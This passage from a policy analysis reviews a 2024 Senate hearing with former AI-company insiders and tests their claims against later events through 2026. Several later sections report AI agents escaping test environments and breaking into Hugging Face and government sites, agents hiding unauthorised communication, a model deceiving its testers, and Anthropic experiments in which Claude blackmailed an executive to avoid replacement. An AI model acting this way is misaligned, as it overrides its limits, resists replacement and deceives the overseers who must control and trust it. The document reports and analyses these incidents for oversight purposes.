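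Mitchell thought the government could hire the right people, but big technology companies were offering packages worth a million dollars. She suggested that government experts could work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement, so they could look "under the hood" without exposing trade secrets. Harris cited the launch of healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, as an early public sign that the government struggled to hire technical staff. He thought federal pay still had to rise, and he asked for more money for the US AI Safety Institute. Durbin did not oppose regulation; when Harris referred him to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, he replied that he had been hoping for that answer.

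Padilla asked about the institute's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the companies would share their models with it for testing before and after release. Toner and Mitchell liked the idea, though neither knew the details. He then asked how policymakers could tell whether the agreements were working. Toner expected this to be difficult from outside because much of the testing would happen in private, which she thought reasonable. She advised Congress to keep asking the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed. She also thought pay was only part of the hiring problem, because she knew several people who were keen to work for the government but found its hiring process impossible.

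Kennedy came closest to cross-examining a witness. When Harris began an answer by thanking him, Kennedy told him to just answer. He called labels and watermarks "forms of notice" and asked what good an invisible watermark would do a consumer. He also asked whether any company was giving proper notice yet. Harris named SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermarking tool that he had not tested. Kennedy said the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about and that he often didn't either.

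Kennedy was just as blunt about licensing, asking what good it would do. Harris agreed that a licence would need a code of behaviour behind it, but when Kennedy asked if that meant a new government agency, Harris mentioned a law professor's proposal for malpractice rules for AI engineers. Kennedy then asked whether existing tort and contract law, under which people can already sue over harm or broken agreements, was inadequate. Toner said it was unclear who should be responsible when several companies contribute to one AI product, and that the nearest precedent, liability for insecure software, had not worked especially well. Kennedy thanked her and ended his questions. If existing law were enough, there would be much less reason to create a licensing body, but Kennedy did not say that he thought it was.

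### Journalists, voters and musicians

Klobuchar and Blackburn mostly used the witnesses to support bills they were already working on. Klobuchar, who had a bill with Kennedy to get news organisations paid for their work, asked Mitchell what AI could do to journalism. Mitchell said she knew many journalists who had lost their jobs, and warned that editors might accept errors and biases in machine-written text because people tend to trust automated systems.

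Klobuchar then turned to election deepfakes. She and Hawley had a bill to ban convincing fake recordings of candidates, with an exception for satire. Another, with the Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require labels on political advertisements made with AI. Both bills had cleared the Rules Committee, but she said Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, was holding them up and had decided to "roll the dice", although 18 or 19 states had acted. Harris praised Klobuchar's bills and listed fakes that election officials should prepare for, such as videos of tampered voting equipment.

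Blackburn wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law that overrode state laws before it did much about AI. She asked about Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in Britain. Toner understood that Meta was already doing this in the United States, and that only British privacy law had made the company more careful in Britain. Harris said he had looked for an opt-out setting and concluded that Meta did not offer it to Americans. Blackburn later brought up the NO FAKES Act, her bill with Klobuchar and others to stop people from using AI to copy a performer's voice or likeness, an issue that matters a great deal to musicians in Tennessee.

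In between, Blackburn asked whether systems that act pose different dangers from systems that only think, and whether this was related to AGI. Toner said all the leading companies were working on agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. A developer could make one by adding a little software to a chatbot. Agents were still basic in 2024, but the companies hoped they would progress from booking flights to running a business. Blackburn did not pursue the point.

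### What they asked about

Hendrix's unofficial, lightly edited transcript contains 23 lines of questioning from the senators. A run of questions from one senator on one subject counts as one line, including follow-ups and requests for other witnesses' views. Opening and closing statements don't count. Each line's category depends on what the senator asked about, even if the witness talked about something else.

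| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company conduct | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| What the rules should be | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Present harms | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Government capacity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AGI or catastrophic risk | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two in the last row are Blumenthal's closing invitation and Blackburn's question about agents. Blumenthal's question about whether the witnesses agreed with Jan Leike's criticisms of OpenAI arguably belongs there too. It counts here as company conduct, but Saunders answered it by talking about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Splitting Hawley's questions about OpenAI into three and Padilla's about the testing agreements into two would raise the total to 26 and leave the last row unchanged.

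The difference between the parties means little because Blumenthal alone accounts for 11 of the 16 Democratic lines, including the last eight of the hearing. He was the only senator who spoke after Blackburn's turn, so only he responded to Saunders's 10 percent estimate.

Counting questions also understates how much Blumenthal said about AGI in his opening statement. An observer from Princeton CITP listed AGI among the lawmakers' concerns, particularly in warfare and biological weapons. The mention of warfare fits Blumenthal's remarks, but it was Saunders who raised biological weapons, and no senator asked about them.

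The senators mostly asked about things the witnesses were in a good position to know, but they missed important questions about Saunders's claim that he and hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4. It was probably the most serious first-hand allegation of the day, yet nobody asked when the security weaknesses had existed, whether he had reported them, or whether OpenAI had fixed them. He might have declined to answer in public, but a senator could have offered to hear him in private.

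### Why nobody objected

No senator disputed the warnings, and the senators largely agreed that companies needed some binding rules. Several were already sponsoring bills. But five of the seven said nothing about AGI, so we can't tell whether they believed it was close, thought it was fantasy or had no opinion. Blumenthal is the only one who clearly endorsed the warning, and he had held much the same view for over a year.

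The other possibility is that the sceptics stayed away, since the Senate did have some. In September 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that general laws on drugs and airlines had not removed the need for rules on medical devices and cars. Klobuchar said McConnell was blocking even the election bills. Hendrix reported that in May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, used a hearing there to attack European-style AI rules, arguing that they would cause the United States to lose ground to China.

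Cruz did not sit on Blumenthal's subcommittee, however, and it's hard to show that any of its members were avoiding an argument. Going by the 2023 membership list, six of the eleven spoke, and Durbin came as chair of the full committee. The other five were the Democrats Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono and Jon Ossoff and the Republicans Mike Lee and John Cornyn. That turnout was normal, since the official record lists seven senators at the September 2023 hearing and five at the July one. A Senate vote also interrupted the insiders' hearing, and Blackburn complained of running back and forth between hearings. Silence doesn't imply doubt either, since Coons backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley among the co-sponsors (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

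The choice of witnesses probably mattered more. In 2023 the senators had heard from a doubter, Nvidia's William Dally. In 2024 nobody on the panel represented a frontier AI company or argued that AGI was far away. Mitchell came closest by questioning whether the idea of AGI made sense, but she also wanted regulation. OpenAI was not there to answer Saunders, and the senators did not press him on its behalf. A panel of critics suited the subcommittee's aim of hearing from people whom the companies had discouraged from speaking, but it was a poor way to test their forecasts.

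One hearing is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. Only seven of the 100 senators spoke, the chair had already drafted an outline for regulation, and no House members took part. Senators with five minutes for questions also tend to ask about bills that need support, so their questions are better evidence of what they were working on than of what frightened them.

### Press coverage and later statements

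Before the hearing, Axios' *Former OpenAI, Meta staff to testify on Capitol Hill* (2024) presented it as a chance for employees to describe the most powerful AI systems firsthand. Coverage of the hearing varied by outlet. The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* stressed election deepfakes, with the vote 49 days away. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) highlighted security weaknesses at OpenAI, and The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* led with Saunders's forecast.

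These reports focus on the witnesses and contain little about the senators. The Decoder noted that Blumenthal expected to present a draft bill soon. At the hearing, he said he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly", and said he would not hold Durbin to supporting it until Durbin had seen it. The Decoder also overstated the panel's agreement by attributing to all four experts a list of policies that was essentially Toner's.

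Both leaders of the subcommittee returned to the subject in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer at the time of the hearing. In a letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026) demanded a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and argued for mandatory independent audits. He quoted an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

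Hawley opened his own investigation of OpenAI that week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. CyberScoop reported that he was drawing on public posts by insiders, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hawley had not asked the insiders about extinction in 2024. The hacking is more likely to have caused this change than anything he heard at the hearing, which neither senator mentioned in his letter. Both senators now asked about agents that act without permission, although only Blackburn had asked about agents in 2024.

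## Have the witnesses' claims held up?

By December 2026, new evidence had largely confirmed the witnesses' claims that OpenAI could put launch dates ahead of safety work and that its internal security was weak. The claims that AI companies play down catastrophic risk and that voluntary commitments fail are each partly right. William Saunders had thought models with dangerous hacking skills could arrive within three years, and they did. It is too early to judge his AGI forecast, because its three-year window runs until September 2027. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and supports only weaker conclusions about Google, Meta and Anthropic.

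### Playing down catastrophic risk

David Evan Harris complained that chief executives endorsed regulation while their lobbyists weakened it. None of the four witnesses accused the companies of denying the danger of AI outright, and Helen Toner quoted Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describing it in public. Altman's two appearances before Senate committees, two years apart, offer a partial test of Harris's claim.

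In May 2023, Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", a remark CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quoted in its headline. He called government intervention "critical to mitigate the risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). He also proposed a U.S. or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported.

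Altman testified to the Commerce Committee in May 2025, at a hearing Ted Cruz had called on how to win the AI race. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He wrote three sentences about the dangers, saying that AGI had to be safe, that it would "create new risk areas", and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He then predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". The statement does not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control. When he spoke, he put it aside and talked about learning to program as a boy in St. Louis.

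Altman's answers to questions moved further from his 2023 position. When Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (official transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Licensing by the agency he had proposed two years earlier would have been a form of prior approval. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, the three other executives said yes. Altman said he didn't think so, though it could be helpful.

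Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not reject all rules. He told Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. He also volunteered one concern, about people who rely on AI for emotional support.

OpenAI was much more open about the possibility of catastrophe in its own publications. In 2023 it published its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for dangerous capabilities that committed the company to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune (2026). Its leaders also kept giving public warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes (quoted in Willison,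 2026).

A company can warn about AI risk in public and still play it down when lobbying. Public warnings do a company little harm and may even help it by implying that its product is powerful and its managers responsible, whereas a licensing rule can delay a product for months. An executive may also sincerely believe that the danger is real and that a particular rule would make things worse, for example by helping China. Public warnings therefore don't refute Harris's complaint. Companies' requests to lawmakers are a better test, and Altman asked for less regulation in 2025 than he had in 2023.

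OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. In September 2026 it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. This was the first time it had supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Toner had asked for such audits two years earlier. Harris's more specific claim, that lobbyists in California changed "shall" to "may", is still supported only by his own account.

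### Launch dates and safety testing

In 2024 OpenAI denied that it had cut corners on GPT-4o. The day before the hearing, it announced that a safety committee, which Altman had left, would have the power to delay releases. The committee's members all sat on OpenAI's main board, so this check was stronger but still internal.

The best evidence on this claim is a New York Times investigation, published in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face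 and other organisations.

This is stronger evidence than anything the Senate heard in 2024, because the reporters saw the messages. Toner and Saunders had described a general pattern and named few cases, while here the executives gave the release date as their reason. OpenAI has also admitted part of the underlying problem. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it wrote that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use software tools. That admission fits the two employees' complaints.

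OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster. His reply does not contradict the emails. But the emails concern how closely OpenAI monitored its tests, not whether it skipped any, and they do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

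OpenAI then made a decision that the witnesses' account gave no reason to expect. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report accurately on what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI probably gave up something valuable, since it expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

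OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a safety test can stop the company from launching a model on schedule, but not that this is normal. The company made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when senators, journalists and its own staff were watching. It had also released three other models that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called "breakneck speed". By mid-November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether that was long enough depends on what OpenAI changed in that time.

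The claim is therefore right about OpenAI on at least one important occasion, but too strong as a universal rule. There is no evidence of this quality for the other companies, although Toner said she had heard similar complaints from across the industry.

### Weak internal security

Nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted Saunders's allegation that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. The evidence from 2026 concerns other weaknesses at OpenAI.

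Independent security researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, according to the story in Business Standard. Pusateri said the company acts promptly on such reports. The researchers had never worked at OpenAI, so Saunders's general point has support from people other than disillusioned former employees.

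OpenAI's own list of repairs is consistent with this. After the Hugging Face attack, the company separated its riskier experiments from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, meaning access that people or programs hold even when they don't need it. Too much standing access is the kind of weakness that would let hundreds of engineers reach a model's weights, though OpenAI did not say it had found that particular problem.

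The company added that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had put off this work until its own models had attacked someone. Saunders had said the gaps existed because OpenAI did not want to slow its researchers down, and the scale of the cost and delays makes his explanation more believable.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's defences were about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors, according to Yang. This explanation is less damning than recklessness, but it still means OpenAI's security was weak in 2026. It probably wasn't better in the years Saunders described, when the company was smaller and had less to protect.

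### Dangerous capability within three years

OpenAI did not seriously dispute the witnesses' timeline. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that AGI would arrive by January 2029, only 16 months after the end of Saunders's three-year timeline. The witnesses and the company disagreed about whether OpenAI was ready for AGI.

Separately from his AGI forecast, Saunders estimated a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous", a phrase he did not define. The nearest official standard is the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. In cybersecurity, this means a model that can attack sophisticated defences by itself, without being told how, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website.

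On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. The company's evaluations were preliminary, but in response it began monitoring Astra whenever the model used software tools. In mid-August it was still holding back much of the work on Astra until that work could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

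OpenAI was assessing its own model, and it did not rule out the capability but did not confirm it either. Even so, if "catastrophically dangerous" includes a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself, the danger that Saunders gave a 10 percent chance may have arrived less than two years after the hearing. OpenAI's announcement was about hacking, not the biological weapons risk that he also raised.

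Agents have reached real systems too. Altman called the Hugging Face attack in July "the most severe event we've seen" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour. On September 25 it said that agents searching U.S. government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no sign of effects on its website or databases. These incidents show a small-scale loss of control, and most seem to have caused only minor damage.

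Other companies have reported similar incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had reported four such incidents by September. Google and Meta have also disclosed that agents escaped their tests and attacked outside systems, Yang wrote, but OpenAI has reported the most incidents. This may be because OpenAI's models behave worse, or because the company has looked harder for incidents or been more open about them.

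Saunders had also warned that a capable system might hide its misbehaviour until the company had deployed it. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Gangwar reported that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive the researchers testing it. The researchers noticed before the launch, which is a better outcome than Saunders feared, but there is no way to count the deceptions that testers miss.

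The AGI forecast is harder to assess, both because the three years are not up and because AGI has no agreed definition. In his 2025 testimony, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Someone could argue that AGI already exists by that standard, but OpenAI's charter sets a much higher one. Margaret Mitchell's complaint that nobody had defined human-level intelligence looked like a side issue at the hearing, but the lack of a definition now makes it impossible to say for certain whether the forecast has come true. Hacking is easier to judge because OpenAI's framework describes a specific ability that testers can look for.

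### Voluntary commitments

The witnesses had good reason in 2024 to think that voluntary commitments fail. The strongest reason was OpenAI's handling of its pledge to give the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured.

In August 2026 OpenAI kept a more important promise when it slowed development of Astra, as its framework required, because the model might have reached the "Critical" level. This may have been the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

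Anthropic's position shifted during the same weeks. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents in July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

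On September 12 Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down, and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On September 25, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

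These pauses are evidence against the claim that voluntary commitments always fail, because they cost money and no law required them. But OpenAI alone judged whether a model had crossed the framework's threshold and when it was safe to restart. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the month after saying that Astra might be critically dangerous, and it plans to revise the framework that had required it to slow down. A company may have good reasons for each of these steps, but outsiders could not have used the framework to stop any of them.

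The September pledges did not resolve Harris's concern that a company that holds back alone will lose customers, because two of the four companies made no matching commitment. If the companies try to solve this by slowing down together, they face a legal obstacle. Lau and colleagues reported that within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law. The suit may fail, but it strengthens the witnesses' case for binding rules, since a law that applied to every company would not require competitors to make an agreement.

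It would be fairer to call voluntary commitments unreliable. OpenAI fell short on one when few people could see what it was doing, but later kept another, important one when the danger was obvious and the public was paying attention.

### How reliable is insider evidence?

Sceptics have good reason to discount what former employees say. People who resign over safety are likely to be those who thought worst of their company's safety practices, while satisfied colleagues had no reason to contact a senator. In July 2026, however, more than a thousand staff members of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to NPR. The signatories were not a representative sample either, since they chose to sign, but concern on that scale clearly goes beyond a few people with a grievance. Self-selection also matters less for facts than for opinions. An unhappy employee may exaggerate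 how reckless a company is, but the emails contain the executives' reply about release dates, regardless of who passed them on.

Insider knowledge also goes out of date. Toner and Saunders had both left OpenAI by the end of February 2024, so by December 2026 their firsthand knowledge was more than two and a half years old and couldn't show how OpenAI worked by then. But they did identify weaknesses that were still there, or had come back, in 2026, which suggests that the problems they saw weren't just temporary.

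Saunders's 10 percent forecast was a reason to prepare, but it is hard to prove wrong, and one result can't show that the number was right. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 1 percent. If a catastrophically dangerous system appears in time, that would count strongly in Saunders's favour, because he gave it ten times the probability the sceptic did. If none appears, the result would barely favour the sceptic, who gave that outcome 99 percent to Saunders's 90. Saunders also said "at least" 10 percent, so even a much higher true figure would not contradict him.

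Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle to checking the witnesses' claims. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said each had violated its rules on sensitive information more than once. Korbak said managers had put nothing in writing and had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. The records that could settle the dispute are inside OpenAI, so the public can't check either account.

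Outsiders could learn more when they had access to the records. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Their report gave the public a clearer idea of how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, though the researchers described their investigation as "brief". Korbak had been their technical point of contact.

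## Which insiders testified or spoke out later?

At least seven people with inside experience of a frontier AI company testified to Congress between October 2024 and December 2025. Most talked about China or children. Jack Clark warned that AI might act against the people who built it, but he spoke for Anthropic and told lawmakers that the harder problem was in China. The insider warning that reached the most people came outside Congress, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

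Only Helen Toner had also appeared at the September 2024 hearing. She came as a critic of how AI companies handle safety. Three former Meta employees came as whistleblowers about other harms, and the rest represented their companies.

| Date | Witness | Role | Committee | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly of Facebook | Whistleblower | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Meta's dealings with China |
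| May 7, 2025 | Helen Toner, former OpenAI director | Critic | House Judiciary subcommittee | Trade secrets |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Company representative | Senate Commerce | The AI race |
| June 25, 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Company representative | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Competition with China |
| September 9, 2025 | Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, formerly of Meta | Whistleblowers | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Children in virtual reality |
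| December 2, 2025 | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | Company representative | Senate Foreign Relations | AI chips and China |

### Meta and China

Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017 and was its director of global public policy. In April 2025 she told Josh Hawley's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism that executives had secretly courted the Chinese Communist Party to enter the Chinese market. She alleged that Meta built censorship tools for the party and agreed to give it access to user data, according to a transcript on Tech Policy Press. She also said that from 2015 the company briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, to help China outcompete American firms.

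Her evidence on AI was the weakest part of her testimony. Hawley displayed internal messages about censorship, Chinese users' data and the account of a dissident living in the United States, but none of the messages he read aloud dealt with AI. When he asked whether the AI briefings had been regular, she said it was a great area for the committee to investigate. She also said that Llama, Meta's AI model, had contributed to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. She was relying on press reports for this, since she had left Meta about five years before it released Llama.

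None of this was a warning about catastrophic risk. She came closest when she said that China was using Llama to develop AI for its military, but that concern is about who has the technology, not whether anyone can control it.

Meta said Wynn-Williams's claims were false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025). The company also said it did not operate its services in China. Wynn-Williams replied that it had an $18.3 billion business there. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company can sell advertising to Chinese firms without offering its social networks to people in China. But she also said Meta had launched products there, beginning with its Oculus headsets in 2014.

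She testified even though the company had persuaded an arbitrator in March to enforce the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. She said the order barred her from speaking even to members of Congress and exposed her to a $50,000 penalty for each disparaging statement, true or not. In a passage she read out, the arbitrator reasoned that an exception for legislators would "eat the rule", because they and their aides could repeat in public whatever she told them.

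All six senators who spoke took her side: the Republicans Hawley, Chuck Grassley and Marsha Blackburn, and the Democrats Dick Durbin, Richard Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar. Hawley promised a full investigation and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day asking him to testify at a second hearing, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2025). Durbin compared Meta with the tobacco companies he had fought in the 1980s. Blackburn asked mainly about advertising aimed at unhappy teenagers. Blumenthal and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, had already opened an inquiry, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) had written to Zuckerberg about China eight days before the hearing. Blumenthal told Hawley he still hoped the two of them would continue their work on AI.

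In one exchange that mattered for AI policy, Klobuchar complained that technology companies responded to every bill by arguing that it would let China win. Wynn-Williams answered that Meta said this constantly and had itself done the most to help China catch up. If she is right, Congress should discount the argument when Meta makes it, though it might still be sound when others do.

Grassley, who now chaired the full committee, linked Wynn-Williams's treatment to OpenAI's exit contracts and said he was working on a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which he introduced five weeks later. She knew little about AI safety, but she gave him an example of a company using a contract to silence a witness.

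### Toner on trade secrets

Four weeks after that hearing, Toner testified as a Georgetown researcher to a House Judiciary subcommittee about protecting American AI from theft. Her time at OpenAI hardly came up. Her written statement, in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, mentioned her board service in one line, but Darrell Issa, the California Republican in the chair, left it out when he introduced her, and she did not refer to it in her opening remarks. When the discussion turned to whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, she said she had no inside information.

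In the House Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), Toner said the chief executives of the leading companies claimed they would build AI as smart as a human, or far smarter, within two to five years. She told the members this was not just marketing, and that even if the companies were too optimistic, the possibility was reason enough to act.

She then argued that the government could, and had to, protect the companies' secrets while monitoring what they were building. Thieves want the models, the algorithms behind them and the training data. The public needs to know about safety tests, the goals companies train their models to pursue, how the companies manage risk and how they use AI internally. These two lists overlap very little. Where they do, a company could share the information with the government alone, or let independent auditors see it on company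 premises under a confidentiality agreement.

Toner's answer was a good response to the claim that transparency gives away trade secrets, and it made Issa's position harder to defend. He had opened the hearing by saying that Congress could not force companies to disclose secrets "under the guise of transparency". John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more cautious than Toner. He thought many transparency rules would involve trade secrets, and that whether Congress could write ones that didn't probably depended on the industry.

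None of the nine members who asked questions took up Toner's point about human-level AI. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether fear of China was a good reason not to regulate, and she said it was not. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether companies should have to cooperate with government testing and threat reporting. "No, most likely not," she replied. She gave her fullest explanation of transparency to Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, and said she would not necessarily require companies to disclose their training data, although she had asked for that in 2024. Other members asked about Chinese recruitment of American scientists, DeepSeek's methods and visas for foreign researchers.

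Issa ended with an idea that went further than Toner's. He suggested that in exchange for access to the most powerful chips, which the United States was withholding from its enemies, AI companies "really must work with the government" to safeguard what they built. He was thinking about theft, not about what the models might do.

Toner also asked Congress to protect companies from antitrust law when they collaborate on safety and security. Nobody followed up on this request, although the chatbot users' lawsuit of September 2026 would depend on the same issue.

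No frontier AI company testified, and Toner did not accuse any of wrongdoing. Christopher Mohr, who represented more than 350 software and information businesses, spoke about Chinese theft and foreign governments that fund lawsuits to obtain American secrets.

### Anthropic and the race with China

Seven weeks later, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, went into much more detail about dangerous AI. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he told the House select committee that it might be possible to build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a datacenter, by late 2026 or early 2027. That is a little sooner than the three years William Saunders had called plausible, and it is as hard to check as any forecast of AGI.

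Clark's best evidence was an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. He said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly when tested, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior in real use.

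In 2024 Saunders could only predict that AI might learn to manipulate its supervisors, but Clark was later able to describe a model that had tried to. It is unusual for a company to bring Congress evidence against its own product. The researchers had set up an extreme situation to provoke the behaviour, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not how often it would occur.

Clark then applied the finding to China, writing, "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." The blackmail experiment does not support this, since the model was American and he cited no test showing that Chinese models were more prone to blackmail.

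He had better evidence on misuse. Anthropic had put 24 worrying expert-level questions about biological weapons to DeepSeek's updated R1 model, which refused to answer four of them. One of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13, and another refused 12. The gap is large, but the American models still did not refuse about half the questions.

Clark asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more money for federal testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies, especially intelligence agencies. Anthropic stood to gain from export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, and from government adoption, because it was already selling a version of Claude to the intelligence agencies. The testing he described was voluntary, and he stressed that Anthropic kept full control over when to release its models. These interests help explain why a company would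 talk about safety this way, but they don't make his advice wrong.

House members responded to the danger more directly than the senators had in 2024. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows that Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat and the committee's ranking member, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and describing a "rogue AI army". He said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. He later asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark said this happened in extreme test cases, then confirmed it.

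Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail experiment should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months before turning harmful. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Dunn's unease looks reasonable now. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company disclosed this, as Clark had said American companies would, but openness about the research had not prevented the break-ins.

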